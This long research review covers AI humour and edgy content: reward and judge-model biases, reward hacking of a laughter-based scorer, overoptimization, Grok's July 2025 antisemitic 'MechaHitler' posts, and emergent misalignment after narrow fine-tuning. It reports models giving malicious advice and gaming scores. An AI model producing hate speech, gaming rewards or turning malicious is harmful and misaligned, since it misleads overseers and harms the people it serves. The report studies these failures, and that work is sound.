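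The machine scorers rated toxic jokes slightly higher than harmless ones, while these human readers showed no such preference overall. The comparison is loose because the material and the detectors differed, but it fits the earlier evidence that broad audiences do not generally prefer the more offensive joke. The higher machine scores for toxic jokes may come partly from Reddit data, as Dogra and colleagues suggest for their reward model. That model was trained on votes from people who chose to read r/Jokes, so a charity that used it would be adopting those readers' idea of what goes too far in a joke.

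### Different offences from the ones people choose

The card game *Cards Against Humanity* allows a more direct comparison between people and models. Players complete a sentence with one of several deliberately crude or tasteless phrases. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied et al., 2026) took 4,947 rounds in which an online player had picked the funniest of ten cards and gave the same choices to five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt told the models that it was fine to be politically incorrect.

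The models matched the player's choice in 13% to 18% of rounds, where guessing would match 10%. Picking the card that had won most often in other games matched 19%. The study has only one player's choice for each round, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree, and even a perfect judge might score far below 100%. But pairs of models agreed with each other in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the players.

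Four of the five models chose cruder cards than the human players did. Bodily humour made up 31% to 40% of these models' picks, against 21% of the players' picks, and sexual cards made up 29% to 38%, against 24%. GPT-5.2 chose fewer sexual cards than the players. All five models chose fewer cards than the players about politics and society (6% to 8%, against 14%) and about identity, such as race or disability (3% to 5%, against 10%).

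Most of the models were more willing than people to break norms about bodies and less willing to break norms about groups, a pattern that a single offensiveness score would miss. Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the shortage of political and identity cards among the models' choices, though they did not test models without it. Every model also favoured certain positions in the list, so some choices had nothing to do with humour. Grok 4 tended to pick the last card and DeepSeek-V3.2 the third. A formula that used only each card's topic and position, and not the sentence to be completed, predicted 36% of Grok 4's choices.

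An image generator showed a similar split. In *Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni (2025) audited 600 images that DALL-E made from descriptions written by ChatGPT. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis requested pictures of 150 everyday activities, then asked for each one to be made "funnier". According to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*, the funnier versions contained more stereotyped portrayals of older people, heavier people and people with poor eyesight, but fewer members of racial and gender minorities. In one case that prompted the study, a white man driving a car became an obese man in oversized glasses.

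Saumure had expected the usual racial and gender stereotypes. He now thinks companies have corrected for the groups that attract the most public attention and neglected others. The audit covered one system and counted who appeared in the pictures. No scorer chose between images, so the change came from how the system carried out a one-word request, an example of spillover into traits nobody had mentioned. For the charity, this means a filter for racism and sexism could pass a "funnier" anti-smoking poster that mocks a fat man.

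Models also judge the same joke differently depending on who tells it. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes by one kind of person about another, then swapped the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for jokes by a wealthy person about a poor one than for the reverse. For Grok 4, the difference was 3.8 points.

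Some asymmetry of this kind is defensible, because the research on managers and their staff suggests that power affects whether a joke seems benign. But Kim and colleagues also used jokes that did not refer to anyone's identity. They asked the models whether the speaker's intention was benign (−1), uncertain (0) or malicious (+1). When an able-bodied person told such a joke to a disabled person, the average score was 0.27 to 0.77 closer to malicious than when the roles were reversed. The models seem to have inferred the harm from the description of the two people. A judge model may therefore score a draft differently if the charity changes who is shown speaking, even when the words stay the same.

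### Gibberish and "Haha!"

A scorer can also wrongly reward text that is neither funny nor offensive. Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, tried to train a language model to be good-humoured in conversation. The model chatted with a second one about office tasks such as sorting a supply closet. The partner sometimes teased or complained, and the trained model's only instruction was to reply naturally. Because no one was available to judge every exchange, Larson needed an automatic measure of wit.

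One candidate was based on the idea that a witty reply is surprising but makes sense. A model predicted one ordinary reply and one with a twist. The scorer converted both predictions and the reply being scored into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The reply passed if it was far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with a twist.

Larson tested this on 50 witty replies and 50 replies with randomly shuffled words. Twelve of the witty replies passed, and so did thirteen of the shuffled ones. The measure detected departures from the expected, but not whether they had a point. CAN's formula has the same weakness with pictures.

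The obvious remedy was a fluency check, which uses another model to estimate how likely a sequence of words is. It separated every shuffled reply from every real one. But when Larson combined a later version of the surprise score with this check, the check also rejected some witty replies, and the combination failed further tests. Wit often depends on words that people wouldn't predict, so a check strict enough to remove all improbable language will also remove some jokes.

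Larson's other candidate was an *audience model*, which continued the conversation as a participant. The score depended on the probability that its next response would begin with laughter. This measure was easy to inflate. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply raised the predicted probability of laughter several hundredfold on average, and a laughing emoji had nearly as large an effect. Removing laughter from the trained model's replies before scoring them didn't fully solve the problem, because laughter from the model's conversation partner also raised the score.

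Larson then removed laughter from both sides. This closed the loophole for eight common expressions, including "lol" and "hahaha", but three emoji and the emoticon "xD" still multiplied the predicted laughter by 80 or more. A ban on laughter can miss close substitutes, as a ban on fish hooks can. But Larson found these weaknesses by looking for them, and the trained model did not exploit the ones that remained. Each of the four symbols appeared at most 15 times in 16,000 turns.

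A scorer trained on human ratings did not solve the problem either. Larson trained one on ratings of captions from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon contest, and it learned to rank captions from contests outside its training data. On conversational replies, however, it tended to rank them in the opposite order to the audience model. Larson's own preferences mostly matched the audience model in a small comparison, but one person's opinion of repetitive office banter is not enough to tell which scorer was better. The disagreement does show that a scorer that works well on one form of humour may not work well on another.

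### More optimisation, but little more humour

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) gave researchers a standard way to measure what happens as optimisation against a reward model gets stronger. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers replaced the human raters with a large reward model and trained smaller ones on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model, the proxy, and tracked the large model's score, which represented the real quality.

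They measured the amount of optimisation by how far it had moved the model's outputs from their original distribution. For best-of-n, the distance is

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

using natural logarithms. The real quality, measured from its starting level, closely followed the curve

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Quality therefore peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Suppose it peaks when the charity picks the best of 10 posters. Then d is 1.18 at the peak, and at a distance of 2.37, or the best of about 740, the winner is no better than a random draft. Larger proxies and more training data made the peak higher and delayed the fall. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d).

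These experiments used general requests, so the same curve may not fit edgy jokes or posters. To draw a curve for the charity, researchers would need to measure a real audience's reactions and separately count violations at each value of n. Dogra and colleagues searched only five punchlines at a time. Larson optimised much harder, but the humour score changed too little to show whether real humour would eventually fall.

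Larson scored each whole conversation with the formula

C = F(1 − S)(1 + 0.5T)B.

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, S measures how much the model repeats itself, T is the laughter score, and B is zero if any reply contains certain formatting faults. The model could therefore raise C a good deal without being funnier, by staying on topic, repeating itself less and avoiding those faults.

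| Training run | Change in C | Change in T | Target for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.059 | Almost none | None |
| Second | +0.026 | +0.003 | +0.015 |
| Third | +0.090 | +0.009 | +0.015 |
| Third, repeated on new conversations | +0.095 and +0.109 | +0.015 and +0.009 | +0.015 |

The laughter score in the first repeat was 0.0148, just under the target. In the second run, laughter made up 60% of the training reward, but its score hardly rose. Even that small gain almost disappeared when Larson rescored the same conversations with the corrected audience model. In the third run, the number of conversations with a score of zero fell from 184 to 110 per 1,000, and the improvement in T accounted for only about 3% of the rise in C. The model had mostly learned to avoid conversations that failed outright. Someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the humour training was working.

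The result may reflect a weak reward signal more than a limit on what models can learn. In the first run, the typical predicted chance that the audience would start by laughing was less than one in a million, so the reward depended on small differences between tiny numbers. Larson also tested only one family of models.

*HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) reports a similar result with a different method. Ajayi and Mitra used a judge model to rank 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts and trained a small model to imitate the top ten. The trained model beat several much larger ones. They then tried two methods that push a model further towards jokes the judge ranks high and away from those it ranks low. Neither consistently raised the scores given by the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, even though the same judge had ranked the training jokes.

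*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) found that no judge model it tested was reliable on humour by default. Some gave almost every joke a similar score, some preferred jokes from their own family of models, and some preferred longer jokes. With a more structured prompt, two different judges ranked nine joke-writing models in nearly the same order. This is evidence that the judges are consistent, but weaker evidence that the jokes they favour are funny, because the card game shows that models can agree with each other while disagreeing with people.

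### Marked down for being ugly

Blandness is the other way to fail, and people noticed it early. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Piotr Mirowski and colleagues had 20 professional comedians write with the language models of the time, and most of them found the results bland. A 2023 study that Larson cites found that over 90% of 1,008 ChatGPT jokes were repeats of the same 25. Language models have changed a great deal since then, but some reward models still push outputs toward blandness.

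The clearest measurements come from images. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined reward models that developers use to make image generators produce more attractive pictures. They rewrote 300 ordinary captions to specify effects that people usually avoid, such as harsh lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Each reward model then scored two pictures against the new caption, one generated from it and one from the original caption. The test was whether the model scored the better match higher. In another test, the caption described an angry, frightened or sad face, and the alternative was a happy version of the same picture.

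| Scorer | Correct on unattractive pictures | Correct on anger | Correct on fear | Correct on sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, which only matches pictures to text | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 did worse than the 50% expected from guessing on all four tests, so it often preferred the prettier or happier picture even when the caption asked for the opposite. BLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text but not on people's preferences, did far better, so the request was not too difficult for a scorer to understand. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training is responsible for HPSv3's errors.

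They describe reward models in general as performing very poorly, but the results varied widely. PickScore, another reward model, judged 85% of the unattractive pictures correctly, the same as GPT-5 as a judge. Preference training doesn't necessarily produce results like HPSv3's, and someone who wants unconventional images can test several scorers before choosing one.

HPSv3 also gave low scores to real art. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, lower than images from most modern generators, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures typically score between 10 and 15. In a test with 2,928 photographs whose makers had used blur, grain or extreme exposure, HPSv3 scored a clean AI-generated picture of the same subject 5.9 points higher on average, even though the caption specified the effect. The clean pictures also differed from the photographs in other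 ways, so part of this gap may be due to HPSv3 favoring the polish of AI images.

A generator trained on such scores can learn the same biases. Developers trained DanceFlux, a version of the image generator Flux, partly on scores from HPSv2.1, a reward model that judged only 57% of the unattractive pictures correctly. For about 64% of the captions that asked for something unattractive, DanceFlux's picture was no closer to the request than the one it made from the ordinary caption. It drew happy faces on request but usually failed with negative emotions. Flux Krea, whose developers tuned it to their own team's taste instead of a general standard, followed the unusual captions best among the Flux models.

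An ugly picture is not necessarily transgressive, and Guo and colleagues excluded unsafe content from their definition, but the bias could still spoil the charity's poster. The films that the Chinese pupils rated most effective dealt with serious illness, which is hard to show in a bright and cheerful picture. If HPSv3 chose among the charity's drafts, one showing a smiling celebrity would have a good chance of scoring higher than one showing a diseased lung. A filter for offensive content wouldn't help, because it can only remove drafts and can't raise the grim ones that the scorer ranked low.

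The way HPSv3's developers collected their data may explain some of this. They accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs of pictures for which agreement among raters exceeded 95%. These rules keep out careless ratings, but they also discard pairs that careful people disagree about. Posters close to the line divide opinion almost by definition, so a scorer trained this way would learn very little about them.

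## What happens when a model is told or trained to be edgy

A scorer can only choose among drafts a model has already written. A developer can also change what the model writes, by telling it to be edgy or by training it on edgy examples. Either method can cause *spillover*, a change in traits that nobody targeted, as happened with DALL-E's "funnier" pictures. The worry is that making a model edgier will also make it more malicious.

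### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when people tag it in a thread. Its replies depend partly on its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. On Friday 4 July 2025, after weeks of complaining that Grok repeated the views of established media, Musk announced that xAI had improved it significantly. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added a line to its published prompt that weekend telling Grok that it could make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them.

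The antisemitic posts came on Tuesday 8 July. They followed a message from a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which called children killed by floods in Texas "future fascists" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Grok responded with an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure would deal best with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler, and it later wrote approvingly that he would use camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into going further, but that some replies mentioned Nazis without any prompting. Later that day xAI stopped Grok's text replies and deleted the new line from the published prompt.

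On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave a fuller explanation late on Friday, and it did not blame the published line. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours. The company said it had run experiments to find out which of them mattered, and it blamed three:

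- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should notice the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not repeat what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging. They also led it to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

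### Which instructions were to blame

NPR and other outlets first linked the posts to the published line, the only one outsiders could see. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the wording about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in the prompt history xAI had published. So nobody outside the company could check its experiments on the system as it stood that Tuesday. xAI's statement also included no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. The causal account is therefore xAI's own, and the company had an interest in blaming an accident instead of a line it had just added on purpose.

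The timing partly supports the account. By Czopek's timeline, Grok started calling its earlier posts an unacceptable error at about 6 p.m. Eastern time, which is sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before. The published line had been in place since the weekend, but the flood of antisemitic posts came only after the old instructions returned. However, the line and the old instructions were apparently both in force on Tuesday, so they may have caused the posts together.

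If xAI is right, only one of the three harmful instructions was about giving offence. The other two would look harmless in any company's instructions for its social media account. But telling Grok to match a thread's tone meant that the people in the thread, rather than the public, set the standard for what was acceptable, and neo-Nazis accept praise for Hitler. The published instruction at least required claims to be well substantiated, though Grok had to judge whether they were.

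The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a later test in which New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The test did not cover antisemitism, but it shows that a few sentences in a prompt can shift answers on many subjects, and not all in the direction the prompt's editor wanted.

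xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. A newer model, Grok 4, launched on 9 July with permission in its prompt to make politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, even though xAI had just taken that permission away from Grok 3. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports both facts, which suggest that xAI did not regard the permission as the main cause. The posts themselves caused a further problem. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about the incident and answered "MechaHitler". By 15 July xAI had added an instruction, which Willison reproduces, not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity.

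### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A developer can delete an instruction in minutes, but *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights and so affects every later conversation. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave across a broad range of unrelated matters. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 after training GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

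OpenAI attributes this to a learned *persona*. To predict text by many kinds of people, including cruel and careless ones, a model has to learn how they write. Training on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely, and one easy change is to strengthen a character who would give it. That character also behaves badly elsewhere. OpenAI suggests asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person would act in other situations.

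In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice, then *steered* the model by artificially raising or lowering one feature at a time. Of 2.1 million features, they picked out the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour.

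Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, three of them directly. In related experiments that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, the model sometimes mentioned in its reasoning that it was playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or an "edgy persona". In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same association in four open models. Training on harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal and empathy.

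Sarcasm and malice could be linked here because sarcastic bad advice, taken literally, is just bad advice. One of the features that Wang and colleagues found responds to long passages of such advice, and a model that learns the content without the irony will advise people badly. However, the finding concerns malicious models that become sarcastic, while a charity that trains a model on edgy posters needs to know whether an edgy model becomes malicious.

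### Teaching a model to swear

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a 2025 report, tested the reverse with swearing, about the mildest form of edginess. Its author asked a model to write about topics taken from Wikipedia titles, then had an AI system rewrite the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two further checks by AI models removed rewrites that were hostile, derogatory or speculative. The author fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the remaining answers, about 2,000 in all, and trained a control model on the original, polite answers.

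The trained model became coarse well beyond encyclopaedia topics. When a user said they were bored, its reply swore heavily and demanded to know what was boring them so that it could help. Its answers to a question about what it would do as ruler of the world often included far-left policies such as a global minimum wage and a near-total ban on fossil fuels. When a user offered it a wish, one reply was a request for the FBI's file on The Doors. Another, much more sinister reply demanded the whereabouts of a woman who had left it.

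A judge model gave the replies about boredom, The Doors and the missing woman each 0 out of 100 for alignment with human values. The author had already changed the judge model once because the first one marked down harmless replies for swearing. The new one was explicitly instructed to ignore profanity and rate only the substance. It still penalised swearing, though apparently less.

The author then read the 75 replies that the judge had rated worst. The report gives the number of clearly malicious ones as "1075", which is impossible and is most likely 10/75 with the slash missing. Two more were selfish but not malicious. On that reading, 63 of the 75, or 84%, were neither. The control model produced no malicious replies, so training on the swearing data does seem to have done some harm. But because the ten came from the worst-rated replies, they don't show how often the model is malicious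 overall. The count also rests mainly on one person's judgement, with relatives checking ten of the decisions.

The author thinks all the replies fit the sort of person who swears a lot, which agrees with OpenAI's explanation. This would be stronger evidence if anyone had predicted that person's politics and taste in music beforehand. Almost any set of replies will fit some imaginable character, so a persona chosen after seeing the replies explains little. A theory of humour has the same weakness if it lets people claim a hidden violation whenever somebody laughs.

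### Bad taste in music

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) tests the effect of training data that seems even less transgressive than swearing, which breaks a norm about manners. Models with emergent misalignment tend to like music, buildings and atmospheres that most people dislike. To find out whether training a model to have unpopular tastes could also cause misalignment, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which a user asks about taste and the assistant gives an unpopular answer, such as that it enjoys out-of-tune recorder solos. None of the answers harms or disobeys anyone.

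On the questions from the original study of insecure code, an average of 15.9% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. Woodruff then varied the training data to find the cause:

- With popular tastes in place of unpopular ones, misalignment was notably lower, so expressing preferences was not enough.
- With longer answers that explained the taste, unpopular preferences still caused misalignment.
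- With milder wording, they still caused it.

The results also held for another model, Qwen2.5-32B. They suggest that unpopularity was the cause, not opinionated or abrupt answers. This experiment is the closest to the charity's situation because a model trained to break an aesthetic norm began to break moral ones.

Even so, an opinion can be unpopular without being edgy or harmful. A reader who commented on the study compared two people who name an unfashionable band as their favourite. One is being edgy, smirking to get a reaction, and might well say something outrageous next. The other just likes the band and is slightly embarrassed about it. If training on sheepish confessions of bad taste caused less misalignment, the model would have been learning edginess rather than bad taste. Another reader suggested testing opinions that are unpopular but sensible, such as doubts about telling everyone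 to follow their passion. A model that had learned to be unpopular would keep those doubts, but one that had learned to be harmful might drop them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, later used the same data and found that format matters as well as content. They rewrote the conversations as computer code, so that a short program returned the sentence about recorder solos. They also rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice. Each change reduced misalignment, by 52.5% on average, although the content was the same.

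Li and colleagues also compared the internal direction associated with misalignment in different models. Training on unpopular tastes and training on bad medical advice produced very similar directions when both were in conversational form (0.80, where 1 would be identical), but the similarity was slightly negative (−0.12) when the tastes were in code. So the model does not connect every mention of bad taste with bad conduct.

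They propose that misbehaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the closer a question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be (the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73). Instructing a model to be evil produced no such pattern on average, which they take as evidence against a general evil persona. But the correlation under evil instructions was −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another, which suggests that distance still matters but its effect differs between models.

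*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that training may shift a model towards darker characters, including sarcastic ones, but proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. That damage would be a problem for anyone who wanted a model to be edgy in posters and careful elsewhere, because the model would have to keep those two characters apart.

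Whether people or AI models write the examples may also matter. Models wrote both the swearing data and the taste data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features that cause misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did. A charity that trained on real posters might therefore see less spillover than one that trained on a chatbot's imitations, though none of these experiments used posters.

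### Which traits change together

Single experiments can mislead, because researchers are more likely to report a surprising side effect than a boring one. The most systematic study so far is *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, in which Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to raise 24 traits, one at a time, in three models. They used four methods: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. After each run they measured all 24 traits.

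None of the 24 traits is humour, rudeness or irreverence. The closest are risk affinity, agreeableness, spitefulness and certainty (stating opinions confidently). The table shows some effects of fine-tuning, averaged over the three models. Each effect is measured in units of the usual spread of scores for the trait that changed.

| Trait the researchers trained | Trait that also changed | Shift |
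|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Agreeableness | −2.2 |
| Spitefulness | Compliance with harmful requests | +1.2 |
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Risk affinity | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Training for cooperation had a larger effect than training for risk affinity, and in the same direction, so the risk affinity result doesn't show on its own that bold models become dangerous. Much of the spillover doesn't depend on the trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, fine-tuning for other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning may undo some of a model's earlier training, and this model did drift back towards its state before that training. A careful test of edgy data therefore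 needs a control trained on dull data.

Hunter and colleagues conclude that spillover is structured but hard to predict. The shifts in one model resembled those that the same fine-tuning caused in the other two (a correlation of 0.71). Forecasts did much worse, reaching about 0.35 when Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the shifts from trait descriptions and 0.32 when the predictions were based on how traits go together in people. For the charity, a trial run on a cheap model would be a better guide than an expert's intuition about edgy people.

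The links were also often one-way. For example, training for spitefulness raised power-seeking, but training for power-seeking hardly changed spitefulness. Across all the traits, the effect of training for one trait on another did little to predict the reverse effect (0.18). The finding that malicious models turn sarcastic is therefore weak evidence that sarcastic models turn malicious. Woodruff's guess about taste did hold in both directions, but it may have been a lucky guess.

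Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained sarcastic models. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, had a larger model play each character, and trained three small models to prefer its replies. Each small model then trained on its own reflections about its new character and on conversations with itself. The sarcastic character jokes, "pokes holes in nonsense" and deflects bad questions. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic Llama made fun of their plan to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and recommended legal supplements. When another user suggested that vaccines exist mainly to make doctors money, it ridiculed the claim and pointed out that doctors get paid either way.

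In both replies the model aimed its sarcasm at the bad idea and kept the caution of the original. The replies were chosen as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often a sarcastic model goes wrong, but they show that a model can be sarcastic without producing harmful content. The result may depend on training a whole character with sensible aims instead of one surface habit. For instance, the humorous character isn't afraid to tease "provided it remains respectful", a condition missing from the line that xAI blamed.

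Steering the model internally toward sarcasm was less successful. It produced a rant in capital letters that praised vaccines as a work of genius and then drifted into talk of brain damage. Sarcasm works only if readers can tell which side the speaker is on, and at that steering strength they could not. A judge might easily have scored the rant as misinformation about vaccines.

### Malice, or raters who dislike the tone

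The experiments in which edgy training produced misaligned answers have two possible explanations. Edginess and malice may be linked inside the model, so that strengthening one strengthens the other. Or the judge models may score a harmless reply as malicious because it is rude or odd.

The swearing experiment is the best evidence of confusion, since most of the lowest-ranked replies were harmless. The problem is milder in other studies. In Li and colleagues' study, one person's ratings of 200 answers had a correlation of only 0.60 with the judge's. Hunter and colleagues found much closer agreement (0.92) between two judge models. But judge models may share a bias, since in the card game they agreed with each other more than with the players.

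Confusion can't explain everything. Ten replies still looked malicious to a reader who made allowances for the swearing, while the polite control model produced none. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI counted satirical answers as incoherent, not misaligned, and read samples from each model they called misaligned to check that most of the flagged answers were misaligned. Steering also changed behaviour in both directions, as we would expect if the internal link were real. This evidence makes the link between bad advice and malice fairly secure. It is weaker evidence about edginess, because those models were trained on harmful advice and not on rude or tasteless jokes.

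The taste experiment is the hardest to interpret. Its training data contained no swearing for a judge to dislike, which is evidence for a real link. But if judges also mark down unpopular opinions, a model that has learned to give them will score badly without being malicious. The control with popular tastes doesn't rule this out, because the judge would have had no reason to penalise that model.

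Researchers could separate the two readings by having another model rewrite every reply in plain, polite language before anyone rates it. If the low scores disappeared, the raters had been reacting to tone, but if they remained, the content was bad. The write-up of the swearing experiment proposes a further test, in which the original model takes over a reply just after the first swear word. If its continuation also turned nasty, the swear words themselves would explain the nastiness, without any need to suppose that training had created a new character.

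The answer affects what the charity should do with a model trained on provocative posters. If the raters are confused, the charity should correct them, or they will reject good posters because of their language. If the link is real, the posters may be fine while the damage appears in the model's other work, such as answering smokers' questions about their health. More training can repair some of this damage. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. After such training, the charity would have to check that the model's posters were still provocative.

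## Ways of writing the objective, and what each costs

Further training can repair some of the damage after a model has become too edgy, but the charity could also have asked for something other than "as provocative as possible" from the start. Under every alternative, somebody still has to decide how far a poster may go. The alternatives differ in who decides and in how the search then proceeds.

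### The best score under a cap

The most developed method scores quality and harm separately, then maximizes quality while keeping harm under a limit. Dai and colleagues applied it to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They collected separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness preferences trained a reward model, r, and the harmlessness preferences trained a *cost model*, c, which gives harmful answers higher scores. They then trained the language model to maximize the average of r while keeping the average of c at or below a cap, d.

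Standard training methods maximise a single number, so Safe RLHF uses the *Lagrangian* method to turn the cap into a penalty. The language model maximises the average of

r − λ(c − d),

where λ is the price of one unit of harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, training adjusts λ along with the model. The price rises while average harm is above the cap and falls, though never below zero, while harm is under it.

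Suppose the charity's search can produce three kinds of poster. For a fixed λ, the cap adds the same amount, λd, to every poster's total, so the table omits that term.

| Poster | Quality (r) | Harm (c) | r − λc at λ = 0 | At λ = 5 | At λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bold | 7 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Outrageous | 9 | 1 | 9 | 4 | −31 |

With no penalty for harm, the outrageous poster scores highest. With a moderate penalty the bold one does, and with a very high penalty the mild one does. The charity doesn't have to guess the right penalty, because if it caps average harm at 0.1, training will find a penalty at which bold posters score highest.

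If the cap is 0.2, however, bold posters use only half of it. The best policy is then to produce an outrageous poster one time in nine and a bold one otherwise, which raises average harm to exactly 0.2 and average quality from 7 to 7.2. Because the cap limits only average harm, maximizing quality uses up any allowance the bold posters leave.

Dai and colleagues would have preferred to make every answer safe, but they settled for limiting the average cost because safety is so hard to guarantee for every possible answer. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) contrasts this average with a test of each response, which counts as safe only if its cost is zero or less. If nine posters have a cost of −1 each and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, so the batch passes even though one poster is far over the limit. Counting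 every negative cost as zero would raise the average to 0.8, and the batch would fail.

To control individual cases more closely, *Every Sample Counts* (2026) places a limit on each training example instead of only on the average. One of its experiments measured how badly the worst 5% of cases did against their limits. The ordinary Lagrangian method's best result was 3.54. Adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation reduced this to 2.499 and made the results less sensitive to how quickly λ changed.

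Other successors deal with different weaknesses:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the finished model will meet its cap, and adds one that holds with high probability.
- *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each constraint its own price. The charity could then limit cruelty and sexual content separately, so that extra caution about one couldn't pay for excess in the other.
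- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights alone and applies the trade-off while the model is writing.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that the basic method lowered the measured harm of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, to prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. But a cost model made that measurement, and any kind of harm it misses goes unpenalized. Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds, and from the second onwards had people attack the model to find more prompts that produced harmful replies. The charity would need to do the same with its posters, because each round of training produces drafts that the old ratings didn't cover.

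Edginess also differs from helpfulness because provocativeness and harm rise together. A capped search for provocative posters will therefore usually end at the cap, so the choice of cap mostly determines the result, however well r measures provocativeness. At least somebody has to choose that number openly, and the calculation about a line of unknown position suggests setting it somewhat below the best guess of where the line is.

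### Asking for the mildest draft that is bold enough

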